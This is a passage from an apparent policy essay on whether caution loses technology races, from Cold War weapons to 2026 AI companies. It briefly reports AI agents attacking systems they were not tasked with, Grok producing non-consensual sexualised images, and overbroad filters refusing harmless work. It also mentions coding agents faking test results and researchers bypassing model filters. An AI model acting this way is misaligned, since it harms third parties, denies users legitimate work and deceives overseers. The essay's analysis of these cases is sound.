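Secrecy also made Soviet accidents more likely. StrategyPage's *Submarines* (2013) reports that Russian naval officers read the old accident reports in the 1990s and found that investigators had identified flaws the navy then didn't fix. Similarly, the Chernobyl operators hadn't been told about known flaws in their reactor. In 1961 a Soviet trainee cosmonaut, Valentin Bondarenko, died in a fire in an oxygen-rich chamber, and the Soviet Union kept it secret for 25 years. NASA might have taken more care with Apollo 1 if it had known, though it already had enough evidence of the danger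 from its own fires.

### Did the failures change the outcome?

Most of these failures had little effect on who won the Cold War. The Soviet Union put its R-16 missiles into service within about a year of the explosion. It kept a large and dangerous submarine fleet throughout, and the United States kept its own after losing the Thresher and the Scorpion. Neither side's nuclear deterrent depended on one submarine or one launch. The Soviet Union lost prestige but no territory or weapons when the United States won the Moon race.

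The United States was also much richer, which helps explain both its victory and its better safety record. Korolev told Chertok that the Americans had greater opportunities and "we are poorer". NASA could pay for test stands that Korolev could not afford, and the US Navy could keep submarines in dock for years because it had others to send to sea. This makes it hard to say how much the United States gained from caution itself, but at least in submarines and space, the more careful side did not lose.

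Chernobyl is the one accident that may have affected the outcome of the Cold War. The Soviet government had to move some 350,000 people over the years and spend billions of roubles on the clean-up. Its early silence angered people in Ukraine and Belarus and gave their independence movements a cause. Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, wrote in 2006 that the accident was perhaps the real cause of the Soviet Union's collapse, but he probably gave it too much weight. With a safer reactor at Chernobyl, his government would still have faced low oil prices, a war in Afghanistan, unrest in the republics and an economy that had been slowing for more than a decade.

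## Were feared rivals really racing, and what happened to states that held back?

The US Air Force kept armed bombers in the air in the 1960s because it feared a surprise Soviet attack. People who argue that caution loses rely on a similar fear, that a rival is close behind and will take the lead if we slow down. American governments have seen races that did not exist and missed real ones. The United States stopped competing in biological weapons while the Soviet Union sped up.

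### The German bomb

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. Germany had some of the world's best physicists. In 1940 it also captured uranium stocks in Belgium and a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, which some reactors use. Refugee scientists had good reason to think Germany might build an atomic bomb first, and their warnings led to the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme.

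Germany gave up on a wartime bomb in 1942, the year the Manhattan Project began. The German army reviewed its research early that year, decided the work would not produce a weapon in time and handed it to a civilian council. In June the physicist Werner Heisenberg briefed Albert Speer, the armaments minister, who concluded that a bomb was years away. From then on the physicists worked mainly on a reactor, but they never achieved a sustained chain reaction. Germany spent about $2 million on its program, compared with about $2 billion for the United States.

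The Allies learned late in the war that Germany had no large atomic bomb programme. British intelligence had concluded this by early 1944, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted proof. He got it in November 1944, when an Allied mission called Alsos found a German physicist's papers in newly captured Strasbourg. The first American bomb exploded in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

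Fear of Germany led the Americans to take at least one large risk. They had planned to build the first reactor in a forest outside Chicago, but a labour dispute delayed construction. Enrico Fermi instead built it under the stands of a university sports ground in a crowded city, without radiation shielding or a cooling system. It ran safely on 2 December 1942, because Fermi had calculated the reaction carefully and had several ways to stop it. Germany had already left the race, and waiting would have delayed the Americans by three or four months, since the team had rebuilt the reactor in the forest by the following March.

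Nobody in Chicago could have known that. Given what the scientists knew, racing was reasonable insurance against a terrible outcome. But the project did not slow down after November 1944, when the original reason for it had gone. By then the government wanted the bomb for the war against Japan. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory, because Germany was no longer competing.

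### Missiles that did not exist and a bomb that came early

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, with a rocket that could also carry a warhead to the United States. In August 1958 American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, the official estimate fell to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Soviets probably had about four missiles ready to fire, while the United States had dozens.

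The forecasters had estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could build at full capacity. Soviet leaders chose not to build that many, because their first missile was huge, expensive and slow to prepare for launch. They waited for the R-16, the missile that killed Marshal Nedelin when his engineers hurried to launch it. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the American overestimate by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which stood to gain the most money from a missile gap, gave the highest estimates, and the army and navy gave much lower ones.

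Kennedy's government learned in its first year that the large Soviet missile force Americans had imagined did not exist, but it went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles and complete a fleet of 41 missile submarines. Robert McNamara, his defence secretary, admitted in 1967 that the country would have built a smaller arsenal if it had known the Soviet plans. In October 1961 American officials announced that they were far ahead, which gave Khrushchev one more reason to put missiles in Cuba the next year. The Soviet Union then spent the rest of the decade building a large missile force.

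The United States made the opposite mistake about the Soviet atomic bomb. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency thought the most likely date for a first Soviet test was mid-1953. The test took place on 29 August 1949, ending a four-year American monopoly, and an American aircraft picked up traces of it within days. Soviet scientists were capable, but they also had help from spies at Los Alamos, above all the physicist Klaus Fuchs, and their first bomb closely copied an American one.

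Soviet haste worked in this case, but it harmed people living near the factories. From 1949 the Mayak plutonium plant in the Urals poured radioactive waste into the Techa river, which had some 28,000 people living in villages along its banks. The American plutonium plant at Hanford released a lot of radioactive iodine in the same years, but the worst-affected villagers on the Techa received far higher doses than Hanford's neighbours generally did.

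### The weapon that one side gave up

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, and by 1973 the United States had destroyed its stocks. His advisers thought that a country with nuclear weapons had little need for biological ones, and that developing cheap biological weapons would mostly help poorer countries that wanted to copy them. These arguments mattered more to him than accidents did. In the terms used here, the United States became absent rather than cautious, so if holding back loses, the country should have lost most clearly in this contest.

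The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then expanded its programme in secret. It set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. At its peak the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. They developed strains of plague and anthrax that resisted antibiotics, kept smallpox ready for use as a weapon and built factories that could have made hundreds of tonnes of anthrax in wartime.

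The Soviets gained little that anyone can identify. There is no confirmed case of the weapons helping in a war, and they could not deter an enemy who did not know about them. They had some military value, because they might have done terrible damage in a war between the superpowers, but the Soviet Union could already have destroyed the United States with nuclear weapons.

The Soviet biological weapons programme harmed the country's own people. In 1971 smallpox infected ten people in the port of Aralsk and killed three, probably after a weapons test on a nearby island. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson et al., 1994) documents at least 66 deaths from a leak at a laboratory in Sverdlovsk in April 1979. Most victims lived or worked in a narrow strip extending about four kilometres downwind of the laboratory, and animals died as far as 50 kilometres away. Ken Alibek, a former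 deputy director of Biopreparat, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that workers had removed a clogged filter and the next shift started the machinery without replacing it. Checking the filter would have taken minutes. If the wind had blown towards the centre of the city, which had more than a million inhabitants, the leak could have killed many more.

The United States gave up the ability to retaliate in kind, which it did not need. The more serious problem was that Western governments did not grasp the scale of the Soviet programme. The anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk raised suspicions, but they learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. In a war before then, Americans would have faced diseases for which they had prepared no treatment. Keeping an offensive programme would have done little to solve this problem.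 Better intelligence and more defensive research, which Nixon's decision allowed, would have helped far more.

Soviet scientists also thought they were in a race. Alibek believed that the Americans had only pretended to stop, until he toured their old facilities in December 1991 and found no weapons programme. The historian Raymond Garthoff has argued that the FBI encouraged this belief by feeding false information to Soviet intelligence. Nixon's renunciation failed to slow the Soviet Union partly because many people there did not believe it, and neither country had agreed to inspections that could have verified it.

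### How far the United States can slow down

The present dispute over AI starts from a real American lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. The first, he writes, is that AI has improved much faster since the summer of 2026 because AI systems now help build their successors. The second is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger.

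But Amodei writes that any American slowdown should be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian countries, chiefly China, as quoted by Shultz (2026) in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. Amodei argues that if the Americans slowed by more than that, Chinese projects would pull ahead, take the risks that American companies were trying to avoid, and perhaps dominate democracies with AI-driven weapons. To protect the lead, he wants Washington to keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment from China and to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models.

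President Trump rejected even this limited slowdown, calling the concerns "a hoax" and saying he wanted to keep the American lead over China (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). David Sacks, his former adviser on AI, accused Amodei of seeking rules that would hinder newer rivals. Sacks said companies frightened by their own models should slow down without asking permission. He added that they had a selfish reason to do so, because a damaging cyberattack could expose them to huge lawsuits. If he is right about the lawsuits, even a company racing its rivals has a reason to be careful.

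China's commerce ministry was no more welcoming. It took the essay as proof that the United States wanted "technological hegemony in AI", according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei was asking for China's cooperation while trying to hold it back. This is a fair objection to the plan as diplomacy. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) also expect China to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently second. They propose that the United States threaten to throttle China's AI development, then drop the threat in exchange for a slowdown on both sides.

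Chinese refusals may not last. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, think Beijing could change its mind when Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, finds that even the position of Xi Jinping, China's leader, differs from Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is". In his November essay, Amodei welcomes a new hotline for the two governments to report AI incidents but still wants strict export controls.

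It's also uncertain whether China is running the race that Americans fear. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as pursuing other kinds of progress, partly because they lack resources and partly because of government policy. But some of them do describe a race. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, who regrets that AI will soon match his skills. He keeps working because he believes other companies would build it anyway and does not trust Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. Americans who favor speed make a similar argument about China.

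### A small gap in models and a large one in chips

Dan Wang, who studies China, writes in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that American laboratories lead in AI models by six to nine months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months as the upper end. Comparisons of public models probably understate the lead, because American companies have stronger models that they have not released.

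Under Amodei's rule, American companies could slow down by six to nine months, which is less than the extra year or two he says would greatly reduce the danger. They would need a larger lead or an agreement with China to gain the rest of that time.

The gap in computing power is far wider. Wang says the United States has about seven times as much as China, while an earlier essay, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, puts the figure at ten times. The essay attributes the gap to better chips, designed by the American company Nvidia, and to spending on data centres that China has not matched.

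Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research group Forethought, argues that this wider gap is the one that counts. Parrack puts it at about nine to one, and estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart. Since doubling the number of experiments does not double the speed of research, the laboratory would work only about 1.9 times as fast. That is roughly the square root of 3.5. The same rule gives the effect of using less of that computing power, if the Chinese laboratory keeps going at full speed:

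| Share of its research computing the American laboratory uses | Research speed compared with the Chinese laboratory | Change in its lead over a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.9 times | gains 10 months |
| 50% | 1.3 times | gains 4 months |
| 29% | equal | none |
| 23% | 0.9 times | loses 1 month |
| 10% | 0.6 times | loses 5 months |

The fourth row matches a proposal in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) that companies use at most 15% of their computing power to make AI more capable. In the paper's example, a company starts at 64%, so it would keep 23% of the computing power it had used for that work. Larsen and Dean estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself at runaway speed, by a year. By the arithmetic above, a six-month lead would last about five years under the cap.

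That is a strong argument for slowing down, but the first row of the table gives reason to doubt it. If 3.5 times the computing power let an American laboratory pull ten months further ahead every year, Chinese models should be more than six to nine months behind. Either extra computing power adds less speed than Parrack assumes, or Chinese companies make up the difference by copying.

Copying could support either side. If China can match each American advance within months, the United States cannot count on keeping a lead. But Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that if American models improved more slowly, Chinese companies that depend on copying would slow down too, because they would have weaker models to distil and less to steal. Copying can bring China level with the United States, but to pull ahead China would have to make its own advances,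 which require computing power.

The small gap in models is thus a reason to hurry if the two countries would otherwise move at the same speed, because the leader could not regain a lost lead. The gap matters less if the leading country can move faster whenever it chooses, because that country can slow down now and recover its lead later. Parrack adds that the United States could turn its spare chips to other uses. If China used half its computing power for research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left for everything else as China. That figure treats the American companies as a single project. If three of them each matched China's research, it would be 15 times as much.

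One of three objections Parrack considers to this argument is that China might pool its computing power while American companies keep theirs apart. Pooling would narrow the gap but probably not close it. If four American companies each had a quarter of their country's computing power, each would still have 2.25 times as much as all of China.

Export controls might also fail, which would be more serious. The Astral Codex Ten essay estimates, as summarised in Strange Loop Canon's reply, *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, that export policy could move the American advantage in computing power anywhere from 30 to 1 down to 1.7 to 1. At 1.7 to 1, each of the four companies would have less than half the computing power of a pooled Chinese project, and slowing down would be dangerous. According to the same summary, safety regulation would add at most 1% or 2% to training costs.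 On those figures, officials who worry about losing to China should care much more about chips than about safety tests. Anthropic makes a similar judgement in its two scenarios for 2028, which differ mainly in whether the United States has defended its advantage in computing power.

The last objection is that the United States might lose its lead by accident. A country that plans to speed up again when a rival gets close has to notice the rival's progress in time and keep its own secrets. Parrack warns that American laboratories are not on course to protect theirs from a foreign state. The theft of a finished model would eliminate the lead at once, though the thief would still need chips to run the model on a large scale.

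### What the older races can teach

The Allies took more than two years to learn that Germany had given up on a bomb, and the West took some 15 years to grasp the scale of Biopreparat. The gap with China in AI is six to nine months, which leaves no room for errors of that size. But anyone can test a Chinese model within hours of its release, and a data centre is much easier to see from space than a laboratory that makes anthrax. Governments know more about China's AI than they knew about German physics in 1943. They know least about unreleased models and stolen ones. Leicht and Singer describe the science of checking what AI companies are doing as nascent, so a promise to slow down would be hard to verify, as Nixon's promise to give up biological weapons was.

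The missile gap shows the danger of confusing what a rival could do with what it is doing, and of relying on estimates from people with something to gain. In AI, Anthropic competes with free Chinese models, as a Chinese academic pointed out in reply to Amodei, and Nvidia, whose chief executive calls the risks of AI overblown, wants to sell chips. These interests don't make their arguments wrong. An American surge could also provoke the race it was meant to win. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) cites a warning that China might attack Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it believed the United States was about to gain a lasting advantage.

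Bauschard also asks what a lead in AI would let a country do. The United States had the world's only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but this did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948. The Americans had only about 50 bombs at the time and little wish to use them. Lawfare argues more generally that AI has no finish line like the Moon landing, and that weapons developed by one superpower have usually spread quickly to others able to build them.

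Biological weapons are a poor guide to AI in one respect. The United States could give them up with little loss because it had nuclear weapons and because germs had no commercial use. AI is useful to both companies and armies, so a country that abandoned it would lose far more. Amodei and Parrack propose slowing down while continuing to build and sell AI, which is a much smaller sacrifice than Nixon made in giving up biological weapons.

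The biggest difference between AI and the atomic bomb is how fast a lead might grow. Having one atomic bomb did little to help a country design the next, and a rival that arrived four years late could still build enough bombs to deter an attack. An AI that does research can help to build its successor. If AI made research ten times as fast, a six-month lead would contain five years of progress at the old speed. The post *counter considerations on ai arms races* points out that people who fear this usually assume, without saying so, that AI could give one superpower a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to dominate the world. No weapon has yet given any country such a lead. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, finds good evidence that AI is moving rapidly towards automating AI research, but finds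 it less clear how this will affect the pace of progress.

If leads start to compound, computing power will matter even more, because automated researchers run on chips. A lost lead would be hardest to recover in that case, but the United States would also start with a large advantage in computing power. It could use some of that advantage to test its systems before they begin to improve themselves, as long as it keeps control of its chips and stops other countries from stealing its models.

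## Have the more careful AI companies lost ground?

The United States may have enough of a lead in chips to slow down for a while. An American AI company has no such lead over its American rivals, which buy similar chips and hire from the same pool of engineers. Since 2022 these companies have made different choices about what to test, what to block and when to release, so how they have fared is the most direct evidence on whether caution loses in AI.

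### What safety training costs a model

AI companies often teach a model to refuse dangerous requests after it has learned to solve problems, and this later training can damage what it learned before. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the damage in reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. They trained an open model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned) on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. In one version each refusal followed a short, fixed line of thought, and in another a long chain of reasoning. They then tested the model on mathematics, science and 1,000 new harmful questions.

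| Stage of training | Average accuracy on three tests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After safety training with long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After safety training with short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |

The short refusals made the model almost harmless, but worse at mathematics and science than it had been before it was trained to reason. The long refusals lowered its accuracy by 7 points and removed about half of the harmful answers.

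The drop in test scores varied a lot between models. In a second model, whose training resembled the long safety examples, those examples lowered the score on a science test by one percentage point, or two questions out of 198, but removed only about a sixth of the harmful answers. In a third, they lowered the score by eight points and did not make the model any safer.

The safety training in this experiment was crude. Huang and colleagues added it after all the other training, and it took 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips. A large company can mix safety examples with other training for months, and it would not sell a model that had lost half its accuracy. The "harmful" questions also varied in seriousness, and one asked for a Spanish swear word. The experiment shows that careless safety training can severely reduce a model's accuracy, but it does not measure how much accuracy leading companies'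 models lose.

Researchers have since reduced this loss of ability. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) found that the better methods still slightly reduced ability. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several of these methods, such as freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning while training the rest of the model to refuse. *SAVeR²* (November 2026) rewards a model during training for answers that a program can check, and aims to remove the loss.

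In one early case the alignment tax was negative, meaning that alignment training made a model more useful. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. Both models are now obsolete, and much of the improvement came from teaching the small one to follow instructions, which is useful whether or not the model is safe.

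### What filters cost

Companies also put filters around a finished model to catch dangerous requests that get past its training. Anthropic's first version cut the success rate of "jailbreaks", prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. But it added 23.7% to the computing power needed and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, published about a year later, describes a replacement that adds about 1% to the computing power needed and wrongly refuses 0.05% of harmless requests.

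Most of the saving came from checking in stages. A simple probe reads internal signals that the model produces while working on an answer and would normally discard. The probe adds almost no computation, and it sends suspicious conversations to a filter that needs more. Outside testers and staff spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the new system and found one serious weakness. The figures are Anthropic's own, but the direction is plausible because the company had an obvious commercial reason to make its filters cheaper to run. For a company short of chips, cutting the extra computation from 24% to 1% would make it barely noticeable.

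More dangerous models made filtering a burden again, by reducing usefulness rather than by using more computing power. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters that blocked almost all questions about biology and sent them to a weaker model. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected the filters to act in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that customers with harmless questions complained. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully test the model because the filters intercepted some of their prompts.

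Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that by August a more precise filter had cut the biology diversions by about 85%. Fable 5 was still unusable for professional drug research. The filter therefore affected users very unevenly, since a virologist could not use the product at all and a programmer might never trigger the filter.

The broad filter also saved time. Anthropic says the alternative was to hold Fable 5 back for weeks or months until it had built a better filter. It chose to accept wrongful refusals and improve the filter while most customers were already using the model.

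Fable 5 did lose time to export controls, which the US government imposed three days after its release because researchers at Amazon had found a way past its filters. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched the model off for everyone from 12 June to 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including one from OpenAI and one from China, could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found for the researchers. If so, Anthropic lost 19 days over an ability that its rivals were already selling. Its new filter blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but interrupts harmless coding work more often.

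### Who waited in 2022

Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, by 2021. Its managers declined to release it, citing the company's safety standards and the risk that false answers would damage its reputation. They also had a search business to protect. Two of the engineers behind LaMDA, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left that year and founded Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters.

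Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude by the summer of 2022. It held the model back to do more testing and because its leaders feared that a release would set off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it had 100 million users two months later, according to a widely quoted estimate from the bank UBS.

Google then hurried to release a chatbot, Bard, which it announced in February 2023. An advertisement showed Bard making a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Bard opened to the public in March. In 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and bring Shazeer and De Freitas back. By waiting, Google had lost its chance to own the best-known chatbot and two of the people who could build one, though the embarrassment over Bard came from rushing to catch up.

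Claude reached the public in March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT. *Time* magazine later reported that the decision to wait had probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. The delay did not prevent the race Anthropic feared, because ChatGPT started it anyway. Waiting hurt the company and did the world little good, which is roughly what Gan's model predicts for a laboratory that holds back alone.

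OpenAI was first, but it was also careful with its best model. It had finished training GPT-4 by August 2022 and spent more than six months testing it before release. It could wait partly because it had another product to offer, ChatGPT, which then ran on an older, weaker model.

### Where the companies stand in late 2026

OpenAI kept its lead among consumers. In October 2025 it reported 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT, while Google reported 650 million monthly users for its Gemini app. The real gap was wider, because a weekly count leaves out people who use a product less often. But Google had closed much of it, helped by a search engine and a phone operating system that already reached billions of people. Anthropic had far fewer consumers than either.

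Business customers behaved differently. Ramp handles cards and bills for more than 50,000 American businesses and publishes the share of them that pay each AI company. Ramp reported that OpenAI was still ahead in March 2026 (*What drives AI adoption?*) and that Anthropic overtook it in April (*Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*). The October figures come from *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) by Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist.

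| Month in 2026 | Businesses paying Anthropic | Businesses paying OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| March | 30.6% | 35.2% |
| April | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% |

OpenAI lost first place but still gained eight points between April and October. Only 56.8% of businesses paid for any AI in October, so at least 28.6%, or about half of those paying, must have paid both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Ramp's customers are not typical of American business, and the data understate Google's position, because many firms get Gemini free with their office software. A count of businesses is also a poor measure of revenue. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from the firms in the data.

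Anthropic's lead is larger when measured by spending. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) shows that Anthropic's share of what companies spend on direct access to AI models has climbed further since 2025, to 55%. OpenAI's has recovered slightly, to 31%, while Google's has fallen from 21% to 9%. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, but Anthropic also leads in Ramp's independent data.

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. The sale raised more than $81 billion, the most in history, and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety. That valuation is a forecast of profits and could be badly wrong. Still, Anthropic remains in the market after delaying its chatbot to test it, and the months it lost in 2022 did not decide the contest for business customers.

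### What the customers are paying for

Anthropic's success would be better evidence for caution if customers chose Claude because it was safer. Fortune's *How Anthropic's safety first approach won over big business* (2025) reports that the company's focus on safety reassured corporate buyers. That makes sense for a bank or a hospital, which could suffer badly from a leak or an embarrassing answer.

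Most of the evidence, though, suggests that coding drove Anthropic's growth. Menlo sums up the market as "money follows capability", and VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026) credits much of the growth to Claude Code, a tool that writes and edits software. In October engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* reports that engineers and other early enthusiasts brought Claude into their companies, and that Anthropic came to win about 70% of first-time buyers choosing between it and OpenAI.

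Values do seem to influence some customers. Ramp (2026) notes that businesses have turned against both companies at different times over policy positions, as well as over billing and product changes. Anthropic made its largest monthly gain in March, just after its public dispute with the Pentagon, but Claude Code was spreading quickly in the same weeks.

Safety and coding ability are also hard to separate. A coding agent (an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by itself) is both unsafe and of little use to the engineer paying for it if it fakes a test result. Training against such behaviour may be part of why Claude sells. Filters, by contrast, mostly protect people other than the customer. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) called adoption of the heavily filtered Fable 5 "mediocre". The filters may explain this, but so may the price, since most subscribers had to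 pay extra for Fable 5 after its first week back on sale, while AI prices generally were falling fast.

Some large customers probably required safety, and for a few it was probably a reason to choose Claude. For most customers, it was enough that Anthropic's precautions did not make Claude worse at writing code.

### Is Anthropic a careful company?

Many critics would object to treating Anthropic as the careful company, especially since it dropped its pause pledge in February 2026. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which more than 1,000 people signed within a week. The statement concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company", accusing it of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for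 safety to attract investors and staff.

The signatories do not all want the same thing. They include Nate Soares, who runs a research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI under the name Beff Jezos. Soares presumably thinks Anthropic is too reckless, while Verdon has long complained about companies that use safety to justify control. But they share the belief that Anthropic's image is misleading. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) calls the gap between that image and the company's conduct a "disconnect".

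Anthropic still gives the defence it gave in February, that pausing alone only helps careless rivals. It kept some commitments. It promised regular public reports on the risks of its models and, as *Time* reported, said it would still delay development if it was leading the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. It also wants the government to impose the same rules on every leading developer. The statement calls the company's lobbying self-serving. A large company can gain from rules that a small rival finds expensive, but a rule that helps Anthropic can still be a good one.

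The narrower promise became more demanding as Anthropic grew. By the autumn it had more business customers than any rival and one of the strongest models, and Amodei was publicly warning of a disaster within a year. Anthropic could argue that it does not lead by enough for a pause to help, but Anthropic alone decides when the promise's condition applies.

Anthropic is cautious about some hazards, by this report's definitions. In biology, it accepted angry customers and lost sales to make a weapon harder to build. Whether it is reckless about self-improving AI depends on whether a pause would do enough good to count as a protective step of known value. Anthropic and its critics disagree about that.

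Anthropic grew quickly before it dropped its promise to pause, so the promise did not put customers off. But by the company's account the conditions for a pause never arose, so it never had to stop work. Its record shows that a company can use filters, run tests and delay some releases while still growing quickly. It does not show that a company could stop for six months while others continued without losing ground, and Anthropic itself evidently doubted that it could.

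### What the White House Accord binds

If caution puts a company at a disadvantage only when its rivals refuse to be cautious too, the obvious remedy is an agreement. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed one with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* gives its title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", though most people call it the White House Accord.

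The companies agreed to set up strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check that they work, and have a board committee read the auditor's reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that all the steps are voluntary. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and proposed a committee of about ten people to oversee it. According to the text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

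The accord is voluntary, so it creates no legal duty and sets no penalty for a company that ignores it. It does not limit how fast anyone may develop AI or require a company to hold back a model that fails an audit. It also leaves out the Chinese developers that American companies give as their reason for hurrying. Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Rivals have a motive to expose each other's failures, but they rarely see each other's internal work.

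The accord could still slightly reduce the competitive disadvantage of caution. If all the signatories pay for audits, the one that takes them most seriously loses less ground. And a company with public shareholders takes a legal risk if it promises controls and then misleads investors about them. The accord is a much weaker protection than a law, and after its first two months it was too early to tell whether any company would change a release because of it.

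### Character.AI and xAI

Character.AI opened its chatbot to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. By the following spring, investors valued the company at $1 billion. It admitted users as young as 13, many of whom formed intense attachments to its characters. In February 2024, a 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself after months of conversations with the chatbot. His mother sued the company that October, and other families later sued as well.

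On the day of the Florida lawsuit, Character.AI announced a message that would direct users who mentioned suicide to a helpline. Such messages were already common on social media, and adding one earlier would not have slowed the company down, so leaving it out was reckless by the definition used here. Character.AI did not stop open-ended chats for under-18s until November 2025. Two months later, it and Google agreed to settle several of the lawsuits.

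Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). In December a buyer won its platform at auction for a little over $32 million, subject to court approval. The lawsuits were one of several causes of the bankruptcy. The company had also lost its founders and many of its researchers to Google in 2024 and given up its teenage users, and larger companies were offering chatbots that people could treat as companions.

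Some of the people involved had already profited from haste, however. Google's 2024 deal bought out the early investors for far more than they had paid and made Shazeer a fortune. The families, the remaining staff and the creditors bore most of the later losses. The strategy therefore looks like a failure for the company but a success for its founders.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has had worse publicity and has survived. In July 2025 its chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler in public posts after the company had told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Around the following New Year, users of Musk's social network X had Grok undress people in photographs without their consent. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, some 23,000 of which appeared to show children. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked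 it for a time, and several governments opened investigations. Rivals' image tools already refused most requests of this kind, so xAI knew, or could easily have known, what a filter was worth. The people in the pictures suffered most of the harm.

Business customers do not seem to have held it against the company for long. xAI became part of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026. By October, 6.3% of businesses on Ramp were paying for its products, up from 4.1% a month before, the fastest growth of any AI developer there. Kharazian thinks it could rise as quickly as Anthropic did, because it has a popular coding tool and an enormous supply of computing power.

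xAI is still well behind in business sales, and in November Musk admitted that its next model, Grok 4.8, was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Recklessness has not put it ahead. But its failures have not ruined it either, because SpaceX could pay for them. Character.AI had no such parent, and Cruise lost its own when General Motors stopped paying.

### Do the most capable models behave worst?

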